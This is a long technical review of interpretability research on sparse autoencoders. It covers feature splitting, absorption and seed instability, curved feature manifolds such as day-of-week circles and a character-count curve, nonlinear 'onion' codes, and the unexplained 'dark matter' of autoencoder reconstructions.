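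"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that the latents of large dictionaries are often not atomic. The evidence is fairly convincing for dictionaries but weaker for GPT-2 itself. The meta-SAE, which breaks the latents' directions into parts, explains only 55% of the variance in those directions, and the experiment doesn't test what GPT-2 does with the parts. A network could have a single Einstein feature and still give it a direction close to those for "scientist" and "Germany", because related features often occur together. The unexplained part of the direction might then be what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists.

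### Absorption and hedging

Splitting can be fairly harmless. In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, "starts with L" split into a latent for capital L and another for lowercase l, which a researcher can easily recombine. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a more troublesome kind of splitting.

Researchers asked Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word and compared it with the dictionary's latents. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction had a small component along the probe's direction for S. That component was about a fifth as large as the main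 latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

Removing the "short" latent from the activation greatly weakened Gemma's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the component along the probe's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. Gemma was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent researchers would label "starts with S" was inactive. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

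They trace it to the sparsity penalty with a short proof. Let w₁ be the direction of a general feature and w₂ the direction of a specific one that is active only when the general one is. Both have strength 1, and the directions are at right angles. Consider two latents with strengths

z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂)·h) and z₂ = ReLU(w₂·h)

and decoder directions w₁ and w₂ + δw₁. The number δ runs from 0, for no absorption, to 1, for full absorption. If only the general feature is active, the strengths are 1 and 0. If both are active, the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

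(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

which is exact for every δ. The total strength is 2 − δ in that case, so more absorption always means a lower penalty. If the general feature is active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, the average total strength falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Dictionaries usually fix the length of decoder directions at 1, which reduces the gain without removing it. Full absorption then gives about 0.27.

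To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classifies correctly even though none of the letter's latents is active and one other latent accounts for most of the effect. They found such words in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the highest average rates were about 35% of the words the probe classifies correctly, and that wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. The measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature, so the true rate is probably higher. But the measure depends on thresholds set by hand, and it covers only one spelling task in the first 18 of Gemma's 26 layers.

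Using a smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes the opposite problem, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together because this lowers the reconstruction error. In the second row of the table above, for example, the best single latent for mathematical text includes some "algebra" and some "geometry". On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but even dictionaries with 65,536 latents showed some.

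### The same data with a different seed

If a network has a definite list of features, two dictionaries of the same size should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets a dictionary's initial weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

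Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, trained from different random seeds on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared only 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these unmatched latents had precise and accurate labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run misses features that look reasonable.

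Larger dictionaries for Pythia overlapped less, as endless splitting would predict. However, the percentage of shared latents can fall while their number rises. In the figures above, 42% of the smaller dictionary is about 14,000 latents, and 30% of the larger one is about 39,000. These figures come from different models, so they don't establish a trend, but they show why a falling percentage doesn't prove that dictionaries diverge.

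The overlap also depends on the training method. Paulo and Belrose found that it increased with longer training and was higher for older dictionaries with a sparsity penalty than for TopK ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a check by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of latents had a match under a second seed, but those dictionaries had only 3,072 latents.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 to see which latents recur across runs. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

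The stable latents contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable ones barely changed either, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the stable ones. The unstable latents also spanned similar subspaces in every run, which suggests that different runs represent the same information along different axes. But these subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so their similarity is only weak evidence for this.

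### Scores that near-random directions can match

Researchers often defend a latent by showing that it has a clear meaning or that changing it has a sensible effect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how strong this evidence is. They froze some parts of a dictionary at random values, or forced each decoder direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and trained the rest as usual.

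On Gemma 2 2B, these constrained dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing one fact while leaving others alone. A plausible label such as "algebra" is therefore weak evidence that the network has an algebra feature.

However, the constraint still allows substantial learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The near-random latents could therefore still align substantially with real features. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder directions, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. *Feature Superposition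 in Neural Networks* also cites a test on a known GPT-2 circuit in which a frozen decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of dictionary on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most frequent, while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. The researchers present their results as a criticism of current evaluations and do not reject sparse autoencoders in general.

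### Dictionaries that keep the general features

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. The main part of the loss is

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. For Gemma 2 2B, m took five values from 2,048 to 65,536.

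The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without the later, more specific latents. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not. If the "starts with S" latent failed to activate on "short", the smallest dictionary's error would rise, so training discourages absorption.

With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard dictionary trained with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents. It also needed one latent per first letter instead of three. But it explained slightly less of the variance, 70% compared with 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Its scores mostly improved or held steady as it grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often got worse.

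Bussmann and colleagues argue that these problems come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental. The evidence is good for absorption, although it comes from the same first-letter task, which *Tree SAE* (2026), another hierarchical design, also uses. It is less clear that Matryoshka training solves the wider problem. The inner dictionaries are small, and Chanin and colleagues' hedging experiments show that they mix correlated features more. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across training runs. Researchers also impose the levels, so a hierarchy in the dictionary doesn't show that the network has one.

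### Evidence that features persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the best evidence against endless splitting in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

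For example, suppose a person often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the whole scene would save effort, but it would make a tree on its own harder to describe, so separate words work better overall. The theorem doesn't apply to the algebra example because "mathematics" never occurs there without one of its branches. Another theorem, about hierarchies, implies that a general feature that splits in a medium-sized dictionary should reappear in a large enough one, alongside the specific features.

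Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of around 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. The researchers also checked three hierarchies, including geography and biological species. At every level, recovery was best in one of the two largest dictionaries, and some general features did disappear and then return.

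This result seriously challenges the idea that larger dictionaries only become more fine-grained. However, 70% of 4,000 latents is only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so common, general features could persist while the rest keep splitting. Embedding models may also differ from the inner layers of a model that writes text.

The theory also describes dictionaries whose loss is close to the best possible, and training may not find them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 dictionaries on artificial data with nested features. None recovered the true features, and none merged them the way the best solution would in a simple two-feature case. All reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents typically had a similarity of only 0.5–0.7 to the true features, and about ten times too many latents were active. These runs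 covered only ten of the 165 planned settings.

### Useful without being unique

A dictionary may be useful even if it isn't unique. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Someone who wants to explain one of a model's answers can use coarse or fine latents, as long as the explanation predicts what happens when the input changes.

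Paulo and Belrose point out that Olah's more ambitious hope, of going through all of a model's features to check that it will never lie, seems to presuppose one objective list. The check may not need one, since two different lists could both be complete, and either would then work. But it does need a latent to activate whenever its feature is present, so absorption threatens it more directly than disagreement between seeds does.

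### Testing for convergence

Researchers could test whether splitting is endless by training dictionaries of many sizes, with several seeds at each size, and counting the latents that recur. Splitting would appear endless if larger dictionaries kept yielding new features without a plateau and showed no agreement across seeds. It would be ruled out if dictionaries converged on the same latents across sizes, seeds and training methods. The latents that appear only in the largest dictionaries would have to converge too, since the common ones already recur fairly well. Rare features would complicate the count, because a dictionary could miss them if the training text had too few examples.

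If the number of recurring latents levelled off while dictionaries kept growing, the additional latents would probably be products of the method. Researchers could test a particular split by changing the "algebra" and "geometry" latents separately and checking whether the network's later computations respond differently in ways that their shared "mathematics" component cannot explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study that had done this for the ten-way split in GPT-2.

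## Are some concepts stored as curves or surfaces rather than directions?

In the examples so far, each feature has had one direction and a strength. Days of the week fit this picture awkwardly, because Sunday is both the day before Monday and six days after it. A network could give each day a separate direction, but it could also arrange all seven around a circle. Language models contain such circles, along with more complicated curves. Dictionaries tend to break these curves into pieces, which makes them harder but not impossible to interpret. Concepts with no simple shape would be a bigger problem, and the clearest example of something close to this comes from very small networks.

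### Multidimensional but still linear

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah pointed out that researchers, including his own team, had been using "linear" for two different claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he broke down into two requirements:

- composition as addition: when several features are present, their contributions to the activation add up
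- intensity as scaling: a feature that is more strongly present makes the same contribution multiplied by a larger number

A circle can meet both. Suppose u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a network represents a day as

r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

The angle θ gives the day and r gives the strength. Doubling this contribution doubles r and leaves the day unchanged. Adding other features' contributions causes little interference if their directions barely overlap with the plane containing u and v. Each day has its own ray from the origin, so a linear probe can still find a direction for "Tuesday".

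Olah therefore expected most existing methods to adapt to multidimensional features with little change. His remark about going back to the drawing board applied only if addition or scaling failed.

Seven separate features, one for each day of the week, could also happen to lie on a circle. Olah suggested that continuity would favour treating them as one feature, for example if a network placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers use the term "feature manifold" for a curve or surface along which a represented quantity varies continuously.

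### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that are multidimensional in a strict sense. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they could vary independently, and breeds of dog might fail because a text usually activates one breed at a time. A circle passes because knowing one of its coordinates leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the two are not independent.

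The researchers grouped dictionary latents that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and scored each group for irreducibility. Of 1,000 groups for GPT-2, the ones for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. In each of these three groups, the items lay in the right order around a circle. The researchers could not say why they found so few other interpretable examples.

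Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Out of 49 questions about days and 144 about months, Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. GPT-2 has the circles too, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

The researchers then intervened on the two larger models. They reduced the activations at the day token to the five dimensions along which they varied most, and fitted a linear map from those to points on a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation's point on the circle to Thursday's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The plane therefore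 carries nearly all the information about the day that the model uses for this task.

They also tried points inside and outside the circle, which ordinary prompts never produce. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, consistent with the formula above. When a prompt mentioned "very early" or "very late" on a given day, the activation shifted towards the previous or the next day, which is the kind of continuity Olah had in mind.

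The dictionaries still captured the circle, although no single latent represented it. For Mistral's layer 8, the researchers intervened using the plane spanned by a group of dictionary latents. On a measure where lower is better, this plane scored −2.01 at layer 8 and −2.32 at layer 6. The plane fitted directly to layer 8 did better there (−2.58) but much worse at layer 6 (0.03), so the dictionary's plane was more robust across the two layers.

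These experiments show where the models store the starting day, but not how they add two days to it. The addition could be a rotation of the circle or a less regular computation.

### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) follows a curve through the whole computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

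The model stores the number of characters so far in the current line of text along a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicts this count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. The curve appeared when researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in these averages. Removing the six dimensions in an early layer did much harm to the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing one count with another within these dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

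The paper gives two reasons why a curve works better than a line here. First, 150 distinguishable counts on a line need 150 evenly spaced steps, so the largest count would make an enormous contribution to the activation. Second, transformers rescale activations between steps, which removes much of the information carried by length. A curve can keep all the counts at a similar length and separate them by angle. So could 150 perpendicular directions, but they would use more dimensions than necessary.

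The other reason is that the model can rotate a curve. Attention heads compare two quantities by applying linear maps and taking a dot product. If the count i and the line width k were both lengths along one direction, the result would be proportional to i × k, which just keeps growing and has no peak where the two are close. Suppose instead that they were angles θ_i and θ_k on a circle. A head that rotates the count by a small angle ε then computes

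cos(θ_i + ε − θ_k)

which is largest when the count is slightly short of the width. The real curve has more dimensions, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this. Before one such head's transformation, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count was almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width.

One head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish all the relevant distances. Later, it represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to average activations predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is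 perfect.

The researchers began with a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten of which represented the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two were active at a time. The researchers could reconstruct the whole curve from these ten fairly well, with slight kinks, but the dictionary split one quantity into ten pieces with many interactions between them. They call this a "complexity tax". They avoided it by working with the curve directly, which took a lot of researcher time and depended on already knowing that the quantity was a count. They expect this to be much harder for concepts that nobody knows how to parametrize.

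### How a dictionary covers a curve

Researchers call it tiling when a dictionary uses many latents to cover a circle. Four latents could rebuild the circle exactly, one for each end of two perpendicular axes in its plane, but most points would then need two active latents, with a total strength of up to 1.41 for a circle of radius 1. With 24 latents spaced 15° apart, one latent is always within 7.5° of the right point. Using that latent alone leaves a squared error of at most 0.017 and needs a strength of only about 1. The sparsity penalty can therefore favour the larger set, in which neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

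Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained dictionaries on artificial circles and found that the loss kept falling slightly until they had added dozens of latents. Their worry was that a dictionary might keep tiling a few common curves when it could be finding rare features. They treated training as a choice of how many latents n_i to give each feature i, to minimise

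Σ p_i L_i(n_i)

where p_i is how often the feature occurs and L_i is the loss it still causes with that many latents. They assumed that p_i falls as i^−(1+α) when the features are sorted by frequency, and that L_i falls as n_i^−β.

If β is larger than α, extra latents soon stop helping on common curves, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as large yields only about five times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce the number found. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved and β was far below α, 3 million features were found with a dictionary of 100 million latents.

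Nobody knows the real values of α and β. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point was the same distance from the centre. They suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often the latents of two published dictionaries activate. But those frequencies fell with exponents of only 0.57 and 0.74. By the paper's formula, the exponent should be 1 + α, which would make α negative. So this estimate is little evidence of which regime real dictionaries are in.

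The experiments with varying strength are more informative. When strength, measured as distance from the centre, ranged from 0.5 to 2, the dictionaries stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Real features probably do vary in strength. Treating intensity as scaling allows for this, and in the GPT-2 circles for days and months, strength was the direction of greatest variation, which makes the shape more like a cone. The paper presents this as probably the strongest argument that curves won't ruin dictionary scaling. The character count is also consistent with it, since even a dictionary of 10 million latents used only ten for six dimensions, below the limit of twelve.

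Dictionaries trained on real models still don't describe curves efficiently. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of dictionary on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the days of the week. For each concept, they chose latents one at a time to explain as much of the shape as possible. The explained variance kept rising well past the number of axes needed to describe the shape. They used only two dictionary sizes, too few to tell whether this inefficiency keeps growing as dictionaries get larger.

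Most of the dictionaries represented calendar years with some latents that tracked the last digit, each activating on every tenth year, and others that tracked the decade. Anyone who labelled one of these latents by itself would miss that it belonged to a timeline. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also partly explains why training runs disagree, since many different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. It might also explain why steering with a single latent often works badly, because moving in a straight line takes the activation off the curve.

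### Putting the pieces back together

One way around tiling is to train an ordinary dictionary and then work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues did this by comparing directions, but latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, so that can miss members of the same group. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents are active together. They used the Ising model, borrowed from physics, which gives each pattern of activity s a probability

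p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents, and s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The number h_i accounts for how often the latent is active overall. J_ij describes the direct link between two latents, and is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. A strong link of either sign can mean that the latents cover the same curve.

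On three known concepts with three latents each, these links separated the groups clearly, while comparing directions did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a scale nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The paper presents the approach as a workaround, since latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

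A more direct repair is to change the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, first proved how expensive single directions can be. Suppose a feature has d dimensions and length t, and the dictionary may use at most k latents for it at once, where k is less than d. To keep the error below ε, the dictionary needs at least

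C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

latents, where C is a constant that does not depend on the error. With six dimensions and one active latent, halving the error multiplies this number by 32. With three active latents it only doubles, and with six active latents a set of six is enough for a perfect reconstruction. The bound assumes that the feature fills a patch of its subspace in every dimension. A thin curve like the character count doesn't, so it is much cheaper to cover than its six dimensions suggest.

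Their alternative divides the latents into groups, each spanning a small subspace. For each activation, the autoencoder keeps the groups with the strongest response and lets every latent in them be active. This removes the incentive to split a feature that fits inside a group. A further penalty shrinks groups that don't need all their dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared this design with ordinary dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 24,576 latents. Their version arranged the latents in 4,096 groups of six and kept 20 groups active. Its absorption rate on the first-letter task from the previous section was 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary dictionary. The groups also kept more detail about which member of a family, such as weekdays, was present. A linear classifier could identify the member 86% of the time from the six numbers of the group that detects the family, compared with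 69% from the best six latents in an ordinary dictionary.

The reconstructions were worse, though. They recovered 98.7% of GPT-2's performance relative to zeroing the activations, compared with up to 99.7% for ordinary dictionaries, so they lost about four times as much performance as the best ordinary dictionary. Written descriptions also predicted a group's activity slightly less well than a single latent's, perhaps because a group covers more than one short description can.

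The groups have a clear effect on behaviour. When prompts called for a month, removing one group's subspace from Mistral 7B reduced the probability of naming a month from 86% to 41%. In other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised the probability from 6% to 79%, while vectors from an unrelated group or random directions had little effect. Inside that subspace, the months formed a ring in calendar order. The method finds only the subspace, so someone still has to examine the activations within a group to see what shape they form.

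### When scaling changes the meaning

All of these shapes obey Olah's two requirements, at least roughly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that violates them. They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. These networks read one token at a time and keep all their memory in a single state.

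The obvious linear solution is to give each position its own subspace. The smallest networks instead use the same directions at every position and mark the position by size. In a simplified version, a network could store the sequence "c, a, b" as

h = e_c + 0.1e_a + 0.01e_b

where e_c, e_a and e_b are the directions for the three tokens. The largest contribution comes from c, so the network outputs c first. It then receives c as its next input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves a as the largest. The authors call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

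An onion is still a sum of its tokens' contributions, so it satisfies composition as addition. But multiplying a token's contribution by 0.1 moves the token to the next position, when it should weaken the token. A dictionary latent for the direction e_a would show that a is somewhere in the sequence without making its position clear.

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace tokens in the stored sequence by changing the state, using three assumptions about the code. The table shows how often the network then repeated the altered sequence correctly.

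| Size of the state | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two smallest networks could do the task with at least 95% accuracy, but neither linear account explains how. Probes designed to decode the whole sequence at once, including non-linear ones, also failed on the 64-dimensional networks. Probes that removed each token before reading the next one succeeded.

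Networks seem to learn the onion when they lack room for a linear code. Storing thirty tokens in nine positions linearly would need 270 distinguishable directions, while an onion needs only 30, used at different sizes. Larger networks had room for linear codes and learned them. Large language models are also short of space relative to what they represent, so the authors think similar codes could arise there, but they did not test transformers. The rescaling between a transformer's layers wouldn't prevent this, because it largely preserves the relative sizes of contributions. But an onion only suits information that the network needs in a fixed order, and transformers may have less need for one because they can look up earlier tokens through attention.

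Even this code was understandable. Once the researchers had guessed its form, they could describe it with one direction per token and a simple formula for how size changes with position. But standard linear methods would not have found it.

### Why explanations need a limit on complexity

More flexible search methods might find such codes, but a method that is too flexible can also find a code that isn't there. The table contains a possible example. The onion account also works on the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suspect that it can imitate the linear code because those networks also store tokens one after another.

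*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this can become by examining a standard test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose a reversible map that turns an activation into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy the variable's coordinates from one run to the other, convert the result back into an activation and let the network finish. The swap succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same change. The map is usually a rotation, trained to make as many swaps succeed as possible.

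The paper proves that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that solves it too. The theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- no two inputs give the same activation at any layer
- some activation at each layer can produce each possible output
- the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers

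Roughly, because every input produces a unique activation, the map can identify the input from its activation and look up what the algorithm would do with it. After a swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network give the required output. The map itself carries out the algorithm, so its success is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task where one person in a sentence gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. If the two people are Kristi and Juana, and Kristi gives a mango away, the model should name Juana. In Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do this task, a flexible map still made the swaps succeed 100% of the time. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map worked almost perfectly throughout training, although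 the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The success rate of a linear map followed the model's ability much more closely.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss codes like the onion if they allow only linear maps, but almost every explanation passes if they allow any map. The paper identifies no principled place to draw the line between the two, and notes that an earlier debate about how complex a probe should be ended without an answer.

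Testing on new kinds of input helps, because the flexible maps worked on sentences they hadn't seen but failed when the sentences contained names absent from training. A control network can also help, since a map that works just as well on random weights is no evidence of what training produced. By these standards, the evidence for the circle for days is good. Its map needs only ten numbers once the activations have been reduced to five dimensions, and it correctly predicted what would happen at positions that no prompt had produced. The onion also has some support, because its map worked much less well on small networks that were trained differently and had learned linear codes.

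### Evidence for and against a wall

Curves alone would not stop interpretability, because researchers can describe them once they find them. To show that there is a wall, researchers would need evidence that a large model relies on variables that neither a low-dimensional subspace nor a simple curved shape can capture. A failed linear probe would not be enough, because the model might not use the variable at all. Stronger evidence would be a variable that researchers can change only with a very complex map, as long as the same map works on new kinds of input and fails on control networks. Many important behaviours would also have to depend on such variables, because researchers could handle a few exceptions one at a time.

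To show that the shapes of stored concepts don't limit interpretability, researchers would need to account for most of a model's behaviour using subspaces of a few dimensions, without knowing in advance what those subspaces represent. The known examples in large models are encouraging, since two dimensions are enough for days of the week and six for character counts. But researchers mostly chose quantities with an obvious order and looked for them with tools that find linear subspaces. They would probably have missed an "onion" representation, which distinguishes items by magnitude rather than direction. The examples therefore show that large models contain simple shapes, but not how much else they contain.

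## What is in the part of the activations that feature dictionaries miss?

One way to estimate how much else the activations contain is to study what a dictionary fails to rebuild. This can be a large part. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the dictionaries that Anthropic trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Researchers call the missing part the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders. (Olah uses the phrase for features too rare for dictionaries to learn, which the next section covers.)

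What the missing part consists of matters for whether there is a wall. A larger dictionary will help if the missing part is made of features it has not learned yet, but not if it is structure that no short sum of directions can express. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, add a third possibility, that the autoencoder makes mistakes about features it has already learned:

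x − x̂ = (features not yet learned) + (dense structure) + (error introduced by the autoencoder)

Dense structure could be random noise, an onion code or anything else that doesn't fit in a low-dimensional subspace. Nobody can observe the three terms separately in a real model, so the researchers tried to infer them from how predictable the error is.

### Predicting the error

They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they fitted linear predictions on 150,000 activations from ordinary text and tested them on another 97,000.

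They first predicted only the size of the error. A linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length, except in some of the earliest and last layers. Unlearned features would produce this result. Suppose the missing features have perpendicular directions φ_i of length 1, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength s_i. The squared length of the error is then the sum of s_i² over the missing features that are active. The dot product of the activation with

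a = s₁φ₁ + s₂φ₂ + …

gives exactly the same sum. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is less than perfect.

Next they predicted the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix B. This explained between 15% and 72% of the variation, averaged over coordinates, and less for larger dictionaries and those with more active latents. The dictionaries' reconstructions were about 10% too short, but B did more than correct their length. A length correction would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between B's output and the activation was only about 0.5.

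Errors were also predictable from one dictionary to another. Larger dictionaries mostly struggled with the same tokens as smaller ones.

### Splitting it into parts

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part, Bx, the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance as dictionaries grew from about 16,000 latents to a million. The linear error shrank. For the total unexplained share, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives their fitted curve as

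0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. Halving the part above the constant takes about nine times as many latents. The researchers attribute this shrinking part to absent features, meaning those that a larger dictionary would learn.

The table lists values implied by the curve. The split of the constant is a rough estimate, based on the reported finding that linear and nonlinear error were about equal in a dictionary with 16,000 latents.

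| Latents | Total unexplained | Absent features | Other linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

By this estimate, about 85% of the error at a million latents is error that further latents would not remove.

The researchers suspect that the nonlinear error comes mainly from the autoencoder, which is itself a nonlinear function, and that dense structure mostly ends up in the linear error. If so, most of the constant is a product of the autoencoder rather than evidence that the network stores concepts in a nonlinear form.

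They tested this reading on artificial activations with known features, using a dictionary's reconstructions as the originals. They passed these through the dictionary again, hid some latents to imitate absent features, and added noise. The noise added to the activations, which imitates dense structure, correlated at 0.98 with their estimate of dense structure. The noise added to the reconstructions, which imitates introduced error, correlated at 0.90 with their estimate of introduced error. The split therefore works when the data resemble a dictionary's own output.

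It failed on a second kind of artificial data, built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions with about 100 active at a time. Here the researchers only left features out, so there was no dense structure or introduced error to find. The unexplained share should have stayed flat as they removed more features, but it rose and then fell.

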